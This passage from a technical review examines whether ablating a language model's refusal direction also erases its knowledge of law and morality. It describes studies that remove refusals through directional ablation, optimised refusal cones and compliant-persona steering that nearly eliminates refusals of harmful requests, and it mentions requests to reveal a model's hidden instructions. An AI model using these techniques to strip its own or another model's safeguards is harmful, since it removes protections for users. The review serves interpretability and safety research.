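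The angles between the refusal and compliance directions suggest a weaker link. The cosine was 0.151 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.119 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.09 and 0.13 in Qwen3-8B. By the formula in the second section, ablating refusal in Llama-3.2-1B would leave 97.7% of the compliance direction's squared length, so a refitted probe should lose very little accuracy.

These cosines are about six to eight standard deviations above the value expected for unrelated directions in the full activation space. That comparison may exaggerate their significance, as the OLMo-3 example in the first section showed. Small cosines also do not rule out causal effects, as Llama's loss of moral accuracy illustrates.

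A different test found a much closer connection. The direction from the compliance family separated replies that complied with a harmful request from replies that refused, with an AUROC of 0.997 on one data set and 0.751 on another. This link may reflect style rather than a shared representation of following regulations and refusing requests. Refusals have a distinctive, careful tone, and the experiment with the added sentence showed how strongly a compliance direction can respond to tone.

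Sadhu and colleagues also tried to build a direction that depended on the rule. They chose examples in which the rules differed but the conduct sounded equally bad, and removed the component along the refusal direction. The resulting direction scored 0.605, worse than random directions in 19 of the 20 domains, and deleting the rule still made no difference. Removing the refusal component from a compliance direction evidently does not reveal knowledge of rules.

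The directions for different domains were also nearly interchangeable. A direction fitted to one domain scored 0.952 in that domain and 0.943 on average in the others. In Llama-3.2-1B, the 20 directions occupied the equivalent of 1.5 dimensions, compared with about 18 for 20 random directions. In the larger models, they occupied 3.2 to 3.5. If the directions represented particular laws, the one for cryptocurrency regulation should not work almost as well on Reddit's policies.

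### Privacy norms

Other researchers have found more structure than a single sense of violation. The work closest to law concerns privacy. Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, used the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its context. They focused on three factors: the type of information, who receives it, and the terms on which it is shared, such as the person's consent.

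They wrote 500 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a doctor discusses a patient's depression either with a consulting specialist or with friends at a dinner party. Linear probes separated appropriate from inappropriate sharing perfectly at the best layer and reached an AUROC of up to 0.84 on an independent benchmark. On that benchmark, the single direction of greatest variation scored only 0.43, while the top three scored 0.77 together, so one direction summarizes these norms poorly.

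Another 1,500 examples varied one factor at a time across five possible values. The part of the activation space that best identified the recipient did so almost perfectly, but it identified the type of information and the terms of sharing only at chance (20%). The other two factors showed the same pattern. The models therefore have separate representations of the facts that a privacy rule would refer to.

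This is progress, but it corresponds to recognising the account type and the balance in the banking example. The probe never has to combine such facts with a stated rule that could reverse the answer. In these examples, a dinner party is always the wrong place to discuss a diagnosis, so the probe could have learned which settings sound improper. A crossed version would need, for instance, one hospital policy that allowed specialists but not relatives to receive the information, and another that did the opposite.

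Wang and colleagues also found a large gap between representing a norm and following it. Llama-3.1-8B disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios. When they added directions for all three factors to its activations, the share of appropriate responses rose from 57.5% to 90.0%, so these directions influence behaviour. On a separate benchmark, the model originally leaked information in 24.1% of scenarios. Adding a single direction raised this to between 53% and 63%, while adding all three at the same strength reduced it to 2.6%. Changing one part of a representation can therefore disrupt behaviour that depends on several parts, which is a reason for caution about deleting a single direction.

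### Moral concerns

The moral concerns that Reblitz-Richardson studied also have several related directions instead of one. The training data paired each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar topic and structure. The models were base models, so this organisation does not depend on refusal training. All six probes reached 100% accuracy at their best layer, although each held-out set contained only eight pairs.

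In the same study, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on dilemmas in which two concerns conflict, such as a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller to spare them hours of pain. The directions for the two concerns accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for concerns not involved in it. Most of the remainder has no settled interpretation. It may represent the conflict itself, but Reblitz-Richardson also suggests it partly reflects the difference between a short story and a plain statement.

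These probes detect which moral concern a sentence raises. They were not tested on whether the conduct was right, let alone legal. The component that the six directions share could also be emotional intensity, because the study compared moral concepts with non-moral ones such as tense and topic but did not separately test emotional content with no moral element. That missing test matters because the film-review direction succeeded on compliance cases.

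### Neurons and attention in legal tasks

If a probe finds information that a model doesn't use, another approach is to disable parts of the model and see whether its legal answers get worse. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, did this with individual neurons in seven open models. They estimated each neuron's importance for a question x with the correct answer y as

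$$A_i = h_i \cdot \frac{\partial P(y\mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

Here h_i is the neuron's output and P(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The product approximates how much that probability would fall if the neuron's output were zero. They averaged this product over training questions and disabled the top 0.5% of neurons. The tasks included multiple-choice tests of Chinese, US and Swiss law, along with mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation.

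Disabling the neurons identified for a task usually reduced accuracy to almost zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on all three legal tests fell from 25.0%, 53.4% and 35.0% to 0%. These drops are too large to be strong evidence that the neurons store legal knowledge, because a model that had forgotten the law would still guess some multiple-choice answers correctly. A score of zero suggests that the model could no longer produce a valid answer.

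Onami and colleagues conclude that disabling the same number of random neurons has little effect, but in Llama it raised accuracy on the Chinese test from 25.0% to 46.4% and lowered it on the Swiss test from 35.0% to 9.8%. When disabling random neurons can change accuracy this much, it is hard to attribute smaller effects to the particular neurons the study selected.

In Llama, 2,055 of the 5,570 selected neurons were important for all seven tasks, including translation. Onami and colleagues then excluded these shared neurons and found that disabling the remaining neurons selected for one task mostly affected only that task. However, the neurons for the three legal tests overlapped relatively strongly, and in three models, disabling those for one legal test tended to lower scores on the others. This suggests that some components matter for legal questions in several jurisdictions. These components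 could store legal concepts, but they could also help the model read long passages in formal language, especially since the legal neurons overlapped considerably with those for medicine and physical common sense in several models.

If legal concepts had their own mechanism in the model, extra training on law might strengthen it visibly. Ho (2024) tested this in *Impacts of Continued Legal Pre-Training and IFT on LLMs' Latent Representations* by comparing Mistral 7B with two versions trained further on legal text. Ho used seven passages, each with a marked legal concept such as "notice of retrenchment" in an Indian employment statute, and measured what share of each model's attention, which draws information from other tokens, went to the words of the concept.

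Further pretraining on legislation and case law skewed the changes in Mistral's attention away from the legal concept in six of the seven passages. Later training on instructions partly reversed this. For four of the concepts, the average change in a layer rarely exceeded one percentage point either way. The training mostly adjusted patterns that Mistral already had. In one part of the network, for example, it changed attention to "notice" and "of" but not to the pieces of the word "retrenchment".

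Ho concludes that the learned patterns do not match legal concepts as people define them. The finding is preliminary because it is based on only seven passages. It also doesn't show that the model lacks the concepts, since attention can gather the meaning of a whole phrase from a single token. But it is another case in which researchers looked for a legal concept where a lawyer would expect it and did not clearly find one.

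### Applying a rule in steps

The sceptical argument has a good reply. Llama-3.1-8B solved most of the crossed quadruples when it could reason, so it can apply rules it has just been given, whether or not a probe can find this ability at one token. In the banking example, it has to identify the account type, look up the matching limit, and compare that limit with the balance. Reasoning lets it take these steps one at a time and write down each result. When it had to answer immediately, its own verdicts were at chance, so its activations may not have contained a correct verdict for a probe to find.

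The follow-up by Sadhu and colleagues offers some further support. They selected cases that a model judged correctly with the rule but incorrectly without it, which gave between 94 and 187 cases for each general-purpose model. Replacing the rule with an unrelated one changed 73% to 78% of the verdicts in these cases, compared with 8% to 12% across all cases. On the face of it, models use the rule in cases they would misjudge without it.

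The comparison is weaker than it looks because it uses only cases where the model's verdict had already proved easy to change. Given how often each model answered "compliant" or "non-compliant" on these cases, we would expect 67% to 72% of the verdicts to change even if the two answers were unrelated. Only Llama-3.1-8B clearly exceeded its expected rate. The success with step-by-step reasoning is therefore much better evidence that the models apply rules.

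Drawing a model's attention to the rule does not seem to be enough. Sadhu and colleagues asked models to copy out the most relevant clause before giving a verdict, using cases where the verdict had been insensitive to the rule. No model improved significantly, and Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by 2.8 percentage points. Pushing activations along the compliance direction did not help either. A model can identify the right clause and then fail to compare it with the facts, as with Latent Policy Guard.

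If a model applies a rule in several steps, ablation could damage that process in a way that a probe at one token would miss. Ablation could disturb any of the steps, and small errors would add up, as in the longer chains of thought discussed in the previous section. If ablation reduced the reliability of each of the three steps in the banking example from 98% to 95%, and errors were independent, the share of quadruples with all four answers correct would fall from 78% to 54%. Running the crossed benchmark before and after ablation would show whether such a loss occurs.

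Writing the steps down could also protect the ability. Once the model has written that the limit for retail accounts is $1,000, ablation can't remove that sentence from the text, and the model can use it in later steps. When the model reaches a verdict within a single token, it has no written steps to use.

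## What the refusal direction contains

The separation and sharing positions differ first on what ablation removes. If the refusal direction represents only a decision to refuse, removing it should have little effect on a model's knowledge of rules. But the direction is computed as a difference of means, so it reflects everything that differs on average between refused and answered requests, and that can include whether the requested act is illegal.

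### How the choice of requests can add illegality

Suppose a model represents harm and illegality along two perpendicular directions, m and g, each of length 1. A harmful request scores 1 for harm, an illegal one scores 1 for illegality, and all other scores are 0. A researcher collects harmful requests, of which 90% concern illegal conduct, and harmless requests, of which 5% do. The difference of means is then

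$$d = (1 - 0)\,m + (0.90 - 0.05)\,g = m + 0.85\,g$$

This direction has length √(1 + 0.85²) = 1.31, so its cosine with illegality is 0.85/1.31, or about 0.65. Deleting the direction therefore removes 0.65², or about 42%, of illegality's squared length, by the formula in the second section.

If illegal conduct made up the same share of both groups, the difference of means would be m alone, and deleting it would not change illegality. If the shares differed by 20 percentage points, the deletion would remove 4% of illegality's squared length, and if they differed by 50 points, it would remove 20%. The model is the same in every case, so the entanglement here comes entirely from the data set.

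The damage would also be uneven. Ablation projects the plane containing the harm and illegality directions onto a line, leaving only the score along (g − 0.85m)/1.31.

| Conduct | Harm | Illegality | Score that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding income from the tax authority | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Driving the day after a licence expires | 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Selling cigarettes to adults | 1 | 0 | −0.65 |
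| Giving a recipe for bread | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tax evasion and baking used to differ by a full unit of illegality, but now differ by only 0.11. With realistic noise, a classifier would struggle to tell them apart, although it could still recognise the expired licence as illegal. A legal test made up of technical violations could therefore miss most of the damage.

The example leaves out refusal itself. If refusal had its own perpendicular direction, and all the harmful requests but none of the harmless ones scored 1 on it, the cosine with illegality would fall to 0.52 and ablation would remove 27% of illegality's squared length.

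The small cosines between refusal and compliance directions in the previous section suggest that real models may show much less overlap than this. But those compliance directions hardly responded to rules, so a better estimate would require comparing legal and illegal conduct matched for harm.

### Harm in the refusal contrast

Researchers usually find the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless ones that it answers, so harm and refusal change together. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in Gemma-2-9B by also comparing harmless requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. The directions from the two comparisons had an average cosine of only about 0.10, though they should point nearly the same way if the usual direction contained refusal alone.

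Sampling noise can't explain such a low cosine. When Joad and colleagues recomputed each direction from different samples, the harmful–harmless versions had an average cosine of 0.92 with each other, and the harmless-only versions 0.77. The cosine between the two contrasts rose to 0.39 when they computed the harmful–harmless direction from XSTest, a benchmark that pairs unsafe requests with similarly worded safe ones. The direction between refused and answered harmful requests had cosines of 0.47 to 0.68 with the usual harmful–harmless one.

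Joad and colleagues conclude that the usual refusal direction is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, not to refusal in general. The evidence is good but not decisive, because a model may decline a harmless request for another reason, such as needing more information, and their classifier sometimes counted requests for clarification as refusals.

A direction that mostly represents harm could still control refusal. If a harm signal triggers refusal in later layers, deleting the signal also prevents the refusal. This would be consistent with the sharing position, but Zhao and colleagues found a separate harm direction, which suggests that a model could retain some information about harm elsewhere.

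### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues then computed separate directions for 11 groups, or splits, of requests that a model should decline. Some requests are unsafe or break a content policy. Others ask for something the model can't do, treat it as a human being, leave out necessary information or have no determinate answer. For each split, they averaged each model's activations on 32 of its requests and subtracted the average for 32 harmless ones, using Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

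The table gives some of the cosines in Gemma for the two splits closest to law. "Crimes and torts" contains requests for help with crimes or civil wrongs, and "unqualified advice" contains requests for professional advice that the model is not qualified to give.

| Other split | Cosine with crimes and torts | Cosine with unqualified advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| General safety | 0.73 | 0.51 |
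| Questions without a determinate answer | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Treating the model as human | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Incomplete requests | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The refusal directions for "crimes and torts" and "unqualified advice" have a cosine similarity of 0.80. The 11 directions form two clusters, one of seven for safety and content policy and one of four for missing abilities or information. New samples from the same category gave nearly identical directions, with average cosines above 0.95, so sampling variation does not explain the differences between categories.

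The similarities are harder to interpret, because ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting an average taken from the same pool of harmless requests. Suppose the averages for two kinds of refused request and for the harmless pool are a, b and c, all perpendicular and of length 1. Then a − c and b − c have a cosine of 0.5, even though a and b have a cosine of 0. Joad and colleagues describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 as typical, and a shared baseline could produce such values by itself. The cosine of 0.92 between the directions for crimes and hate speech is much better evidence of a common representation.

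None of the splits isolates legal grounds for refusing. Helping with a crime is usually harmful as well as illegal, so the crimes direction can't separate the two. A model may decline to give legal advice because it is not a lawyer, even when the client's plan is lawful. Sorting by subject doesn't help either, because requests about politics and law occur in all 11 splits. Joad and colleagues also classified the reasons models gave for refusing, but put "harmful, illegal, or unethical" into one category. Their results therefore can't show whether any refusal depended on a legal judgment.

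### Similar effects from different directions

When Joad and colleagues added any of the 11 directions strongly enough, all three models usually refused nearly everything, including harmless requests. They compare this to turning a single control knob. The directions look similar partly because of a ceiling effect, since any two that cause 100% refusal look identical. At a moderate strength in Gemma, the direction for unqualified advice made the model refuse 82% of the harmless test requests, while the direction for treating the model as human made it refuse 38%. Both made it refuse at least 95% of the harmful ones.

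The directions also changed the wording of refusals. In Gemma, the direction for treating the model as human produced refusals that cited only the model's limited abilities, while the direction for unqualified advice produced refusals that cited safety or ethics. To test whether the requests' topics caused this difference, Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite the unsafe requests to invite a refusal based on inability, while keeping their topics. The direction computed from these rewrites raised the number of refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other kinds of rewriting had no such effect, so the experiment only partly separates the stated reason from the topic.

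Deleting the directions produced larger differences. In Gemma, none of the 11 directions removed more than 14.1% of refusals, whereas a direction computed from a mixture of the splits removed 81.1%. The method of selecting requests also matters. Two directions computed from the same data set, but with different selection methods, removed 1.8% and 75.8% of Gemma's refusals. A legal test after the less effective edit would mostly measure a model that still refuses.

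### Shared and specific features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller components inside the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here b is a constant, d_j is the direction for dictionary entry j, and z_j is its strength, which is zero for most entries. Researchers call the entries features, and a feature often responds to a recognisable kind of text. Two refusal directions that point different ways can still combine many of the same features in different proportions.

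For each split, Joad and colleagues measured how much more often each feature was active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. They report a reusable core of features shared by all the splits and a tail of features specific to certain styles or subjects. Gemma's dictionary had 16,384 features per layer, and they listed the 1,000 with the largest differences for each split. In each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists.

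This overlap probably exaggerates the size of the core. In a sparse autoencoder of the same size for the same model, only about 91 features are active at a time. If that also holds here, 1,000 features can on average be at most 9 percentage points more common on refused requests than on answered ones, so many of them can be only weakly connected with refusal. The shared harmless requests also make the lists more alike. Adding only ten top features per split increased refusals in Gemma, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects, which is better evidence for a common core.

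It is also unclear whether the core contains anything about law. GPT-4 labelled the features by reading the requests that activated them most. It first labelled one shared feature "Prohibited/illicit content", then relabelled it "Harmful content creation requests" after comparing it with other features. The change matters here because only the first label refers to prohibition. The more specific features include one for requests about how to commit crimes and others for the legal disclaimers common in refusals to give advice. Deleting a refusal direction could affect these features too, but Joad and colleagues did not test the effect on legal knowledge.

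### Refusals about harm and about the model itself

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) studied two kinds of request that Gemma-2-9B refuses: requests for harmful content and requests to reveal its hidden instructions or safety rules. For each kind, they trained a linear classifier to separate those requests from neutral questions. The two classifiers' directions were far from parallel, with a cosine of 0.252.

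They then deleted the features most closely associated with each direction, using a sparse autoencoder:

| Features deleted | Harmful requests refused | Requests about the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those for harm | 55% | 100% |
| Those for questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

The effect is clearly selective, but the 35% overstates how much more the model disclosed, because deleting these features mostly changed how it avoided the question. On a second measure, which separated formal refusals from evasive answers, formal refusals of requests about the model fell from 65% to 40% and evasions rose from 35% to 50%, so only 10% of answers were neither.

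Khindkar and Povarova also added the difference of means for harmful requests while Gemma responded to questions about itself. It still refused most of them, but words and phrases such as "harmful", "illegal" and "I cannot provide" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16. When asked for its safety guidelines, the edited model refused to assist in "any illegal or harmful activities", although the request was legal. A refusal that mentions the law is therefore weak evidence that the model has made a legal judgment. If ablation removes such phrases, the model may have lost a way of refusing without losing any legal knowledge.

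The study found the directions using only ten requests of each kind. With so few examples and thousands of dimensions, many directions separate the groups perfectly. The classifier's direction for harm had a cosine of 0.68 with the difference of means from the same requests, so 54% of its squared length lay outside the usual refusal direction. The method of calculation can therefore change the direction even when the requests are identical.

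### Cones of refusal directions

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction can be enough to control refusal, but this leaves open whether other directions could do the same. Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation to search seven chat models for directions that caused refusal when added and prevented it when deleted, while changing answers to harmless requests as little as possible.

They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone with N perpendicular basis directions b₁ to b_N contains every combination

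$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

in which at least one λ is greater than zero. In two dimensions, a cone is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows. All the models had cones of up to five dimensions, although more directions within a cone worked poorly as its dimension grew, especially in smaller models.

Deleting different directions in the same cone can have different side effects, even if each deletion prevents refusal equally well. Suppose b₁ has a cosine of 0.65 with the illegality direction and b₂ is perpendicular to the illegality direction. Deleting b₁ removes 42% of the illegality direction's squared length, deleting the direction halfway between b₁ and b₂ removes 21%, and deleting b₂ removes none.

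Wollschläger and colleagues measured a difference of this kind on standard benchmarks. The table compares percentage scores after deleting the usual difference-of-means direction with those after deleting a single direction found by optimisation.

| Model and test | Original | Difference of means deleted | Optimised direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, MMLU | 58.1 | 55.5 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3 8B, TruthfulQA | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
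| Qwen2.5 14B, MMLU | 76.9 | 75.7 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 70.8 | 63.4 | 67.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MMLU | 30.5 | 30.3 | 29.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, TruthfulQA | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 |

The two edits prevented refusal about equally well in each of these models. Llama's loss of 2.6 points on MMLU came from deleting that particular direction, since the other edit stopped the model from refusing without that loss. The optimised direction was no better for Gemma's MMLU score, and it still lowered every TruthfulQA score. These overall scores don't show whether either edit affected MMLU's legal questions.

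These results are evidence against the simplest version of the sharing position, that removing refusal necessarily removes the knowledge measured by such tests. They also make small side effects weaker evidence for the separation position, because an optimiser can select a direction for having small side effects on harmless requests.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other through later layers, which representational independence rules out. For a refusal direction r and another direction g, this standard requires

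$$\cos(h_\ell, g) = \cos(h_\ell^{-r}, g) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(h_\ell, r) = \cos(h_\ell^{-g}, r)$$

at every layer ℓ in the set, where the superscript −r or −g marks activations from a run with that direction deleted. Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that nearly met this standard with respect to the usual direction and one another. Deleting any of them prevented refusal far more often than deleting random directions did, although the later ones they found were less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects added up when they deleted several together, which supports their conclusion that refusal has more than one mechanism.

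If g represented legality, the same standard would test separation much more strictly than measuring an angle would. But Wollschläger and colleagues checked independence on harmful instructions, and two directions that are independent on those instructions could still interact when the model answers a question about tax law. They also optimised all the refusal directions towards the same sample replies, so they may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal.

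### Refusal and persona

Researchers can also make a model refuse less often without modifying its refusal direction. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a direction for a "compliant persona", a tendency to answer fully and without evasion, and added that direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On 313 harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen.

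Many of the new answers did not usefully comply with the request. In Llama, the automated judges classed 42.2% of the replies as harmful and 56.2% as neither a refusal nor harmful, a category that mostly contains incoherent or irrelevant text. Counting only refusals would have greatly overestimated how often the model complied.

The cosine between the persona and refusal directions was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so adding the persona did not just cancel the refusal direction. When Zhong and Li added the refusal direction back at an early layer in Llama, the refusal rate stayed at 2.6%. Adding it at one late layer raised the rate to 42.8%, and adding it at two raised it to 65.5%. They infer that the model still computes refusal but that the persona later prevents it from being expressed.

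The experiment is weaker evidence for this account than it appears from the numbers. Zhong and Li added the persona direction after the early layer where they tried to restore refusal, so it could only interfere with refusal in later layers. Deleting the persona direction raised Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%, but they deleted it at the same layer where they had just added it. Deleting it two layers later is a more informative test. This gave a refusal rate of 85.9%, compared with 1.6% when they deleted a random direction there.

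The contrast used to find the persona direction also includes refusal. Zhong and Li told the models to answer completely in one set of prompts and to be evasive, suspicious or unwilling to help in the other. The resulting direction could as easily be another refusal direction as a representation of persona. In either case, an edit can remove refusal even when its direction is mostly different from the usual refusal direction. Such an edit might affect knowledge of law quite differently.

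### Why the token and the layer matter

The same requests can produce different refusal directions, depending on the token used to compute them. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers usually use the last token of the prompt, but in their comparison harm stood out more clearly at the end of the instruction, which comes earlier. If a model represents illegality while reading the facts, that representation might be strong at the earlier token and weak at the later one. Removing one direction would then remove more of it than removing the other, even if the requests were perfectly matched.

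The layer a refusal direction is taken from matters because each layer adds to the residual stream. Khindkar and Povarova found that the features most associated with harmful requests at an early layer of Gemma concerned procedures, such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions. At a late layer, they concerned apologies, warnings and calls for help. Deleting the early-layer features had almost no effect on refusals of harmful requests. Deleting the middle-layer features had a strong and selective effect, and deleting the late-layer features also weakened refusals of questions about the model itself. A direction from a late layer may therefore contain more of the language of refusal and less of the content that led to it. They studied only three of the 42 layers, so they could not locate where this change happens.

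Researchers also discard most candidate directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, Wollschläger and colleagues found only one combination of token and layer whose difference of means both reliably caused refusal when added and passed the usual test for side effects on harmless requests. As the third section explained, passing such a test is little evidence that removing a direction leaves legal judgment intact.

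Two studies can therefore remove different information when they delete "the refusal direction" from the same model. If one found that the model became worse at applying tax rules and the other found no change, both could be right. Researchers would have to vary the requests, the token, the layer and the method one at a time, and give every edited model the same legal test, to tell which caused the difference.

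## Moral judgment before and after refusal is removed

The separation and sharing positions also differ over what refusal depends on. A model could refuse based on everything it represents about right and wrong, or only on a rough signal that a request is dangerous. In the first case, the refusal direction may carry moral information that the model also needs to judge conduct.

The closest causal test is Reblitz-Richardson's September 2026 study of refusal in OLMo-3, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS. It first measures which information inside a model changes its tendency to refuse, then deletes the refusal direction in three of the models and checks how well they still judge moral scenarios.

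### The moral subspace and the three directions

The study represents moral content with a subspace made up of all the combinations of three directions. Each direction comes from a different collection of texts: a set of fables, Moral Stories, and the ETHICS benchmark of everyday moral scenarios. Reblitz-Richardson computed each direction by subtracting the average activation for neutral texts from the average for similar texts with moral content. In one illustrative pair, the moral text describes a woman returning extra change that a cashier gave her by mistake, and the neutral text describes her counting her change before leaving the shop. The three directions overlap but are clearly distinct.

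| Object | What it contrasts | Where the activations come from |
|---|---|---|
| Moral subspace | Moral and neutral texts | The words of the text, averaged |
| Refusal direction | Requests the model refuses and requests it answers | The last formatting token before the reply |
| Judgment direction | Disapproving and approving verdicts | The same formatting token |
| Harm direction | Matched harmful and harmless requests | The end of the instruction |

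The refusal and judgment directions come from the same token, so a researcher can change the model's activations once and see how far the scores move along both directions.

### Moral content comes before refusal

Ai2 publishes versions of OLMo-3 saved at many points in training, so Reblitz-Richardson could check when each representation appeared. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the moral subspace already had a cosine of 0.869 with its form at the end of pretraining, and this later rose to 0.999. The first stage of chat training then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757 with the base model's version, and later stages hardly moved it.

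The base model has a much weaker precursor of the chat model's refusal direction. Its direction between harmful and harmless requests had a cosine of only 0.155 with the refusal direction. Comparable random directions rarely exceed 0.070, so the precursor is real. Noise can't explain the low cosine, because separate halves of the requests gave almost identical directions.

Reblitz-Richardson exaggerates the difference by contrasting 0.155 with 0.999, because 0.999 comes from comparing two stages of pretraining. The matching figure for the change from base model to chat model is 0.757. Part of the remaining gap may be due to the tokens used, since one measurement is taken at the formatting token before a reply and the other at ordinary words. A base model has always processed ordinary words but has had little reason to use the formatting token the way a chat model does.

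The result can be true alongside the finding by Arditi and colleagues that base models already respond to harmful instructions along the later refusal direction, although the two seem to conflict. Suppose the base model's averages for harmful and harmless requests lie 20 units apart. If the cosine between that difference and the later refusal direction is 0.155, the averages differ by 3.1 units along the refusal direction. That would separate the two groups well if the noise along that direction had a standard deviation of 1.

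OLMo-3 had moral representations before it learned to refuse, so chat training could have made refusal depend on them. Only 0.14 of the refusal direction's length lies in the moral subspace, so deleting that direction would remove at most 2% of the squared length of any direction in the subspace. But at the token where refusal forms, even known moral directions overlap with one another less than random directions typically can, so a low overlap there is weak evidence either way.

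### Copying moral content between requests

Reblitz-Richardson therefore used interchange patching. The method starts with two matched requests, A and B, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help keeping honest records of the employer's funds. A full patch replaces activations from A's run with those from B's. A restricted patch copies only the part of the difference that lies in a chosen subspace:

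$$h_A' = h_A + P_k\,(h_B - h_A)$$

Here P_k keeps the part of an activation that lies in a subspace with k dimensions and deletes the rest. The transfer to refusal is then

$$R_{\text{refusal}}(k) = \frac{\text{change in the refusal score after the restricted patch}}{\text{change in the refusal score after the full patch}}$$

and the transfer to judgment is the same ratio for the judgment score. In the first run on OLMo-3, with 23 pairs, the full patch moved the refusal score by −0.0833 and a patch restricted to the three-dimensional moral subspace moved it by −0.0282. The transfer was therefore 0.34. A patch restricted to three random dimensions moved the score by only −0.0005, so the moral subspace does carry something that affects refusal.

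The main experiment enlarged the subspace step by step, using the directions along which moral and neutral texts differ most. It combined the first 23 pairs with 19 new ones.

| Moral dimensions copied | Transfer to refusal (95% interval) | Transfer to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.66 |

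Copying more dimensions of moral content kept changing the judgment score, but going beyond three had no further effect on refusal. Copying the harm direction alone produced a transfer to refusal of 0.33, about as much as copying any of the moral subspaces. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusals depend on whether the model represents a request as harmful, and hardly at all on the rest of what it represents about morality.

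The numbers don't fully support the first half of that conclusion. If the harm direction reproduces a third of the effect, the other two-thirds comes from something the study doesn't identify. It could be topic, wording, or illegality, since embezzlement, unlike honest bookkeeping, is illegal as well as harmful. For the same reason, the harm direction itself may include some information about legality.

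The second half has better support but is still uncertain. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the harm direction from the moral subspace, patching the remainder still moved the refusal score by −0.0133, or 16% of the full effect. The confidence interval excludes zero, but the effect is smaller than the study was designed to detect. The difference between judgment and refusal is also uncertain. For the three-dimensional moral subspace it is 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling it would take about 140 pairs. The larger difference at 16 dimensions has no confidence interval. The refusal figure there is clearly below 0.66, but that comparison treats 0.66 as exact.

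The 19 new pairs showed the same pattern of refusal as the earlier pairs, which is a useful replication, although their results were inconclusive on their own. The judgment results have not been replicated, because they all come from a single set of pairs.

All these figures are scores measured inside the model, and OLMo-3 is an odd choice for studying refusal. On a set of requests graded by seriousness, from household budgeting to money laundering, it refused only about 17% of the most serious ones, so it may not have learned to connect refusal with much else.

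### Llama and Qwen

Patching harmful content into Llama halfway through the network, where the OLMo-3 measurements were taken, raised the refusal score, but patching it out had no consistent effect. At earlier layers, patching it out did lower the score. Reblitz-Richardson infers that Llama's refusal is already determined by the halfway point, so patching there is too late to prevent it. A fair comparison of the two models would use an earlier layer, before refusal is determined in either.

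| Model and depth | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to judgment | Transfer to refusal from the harm direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, halfway | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-3, earlier layer | 0.43 | 0.53 | Not given |
| Llama-3.1-8B, earlier layer | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, halfway | 0.54 | About 0.66 | 0.38 |

In Llama, the moral subspace accounts for most of the effect on both refusal and judgment. This directly supports the sharing position, at least in one model. OLMo-3 also looks less unusual in the matched comparison, because its gap between judgment and refusal shrinks from 0.42 to 0.10 at the earlier layer. The clearest difference between the two models at that layer is that moral content influences refusal about twice as much in Llama as in OLMo-3.

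It is less clear whether that content is specifically moral. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether a richer representation of harm could explain Llama's result, using four dimensions taken from requests of increasing severity. These captured 0.21 of the moral content that drives Llama's refusals, so harm is a poor explanation. However, four dimensions taken from positive and negative sentiment captured 0.24. Some of the content in the moral subspace could therefore be general unpleasantness, which was also enough to identify most violations in the compliance data.

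Qwen's result is unresolved. Its refusals depend on more than the harm direction, but the gap between judgment and refusal is 0.12, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.25 on only 19 pairs. Qwen could be like Llama or somewhere between Llama and OLMo-3. GPT-OSS can't be part of a before-and-after comparison because it has no patching result and no single direction removed its refusals while leaving its text coherent.

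### Forty-eight scenarios

The ablation experiment tests the question more directly. Reblitz-Richardson gave three models 48 multiple-choice moral scenarios before and after deleting the refusal direction from each. The test is small, so one changed answer shifts a model's accuracy by about two percentage points.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Moral accuracy | Scenarios judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
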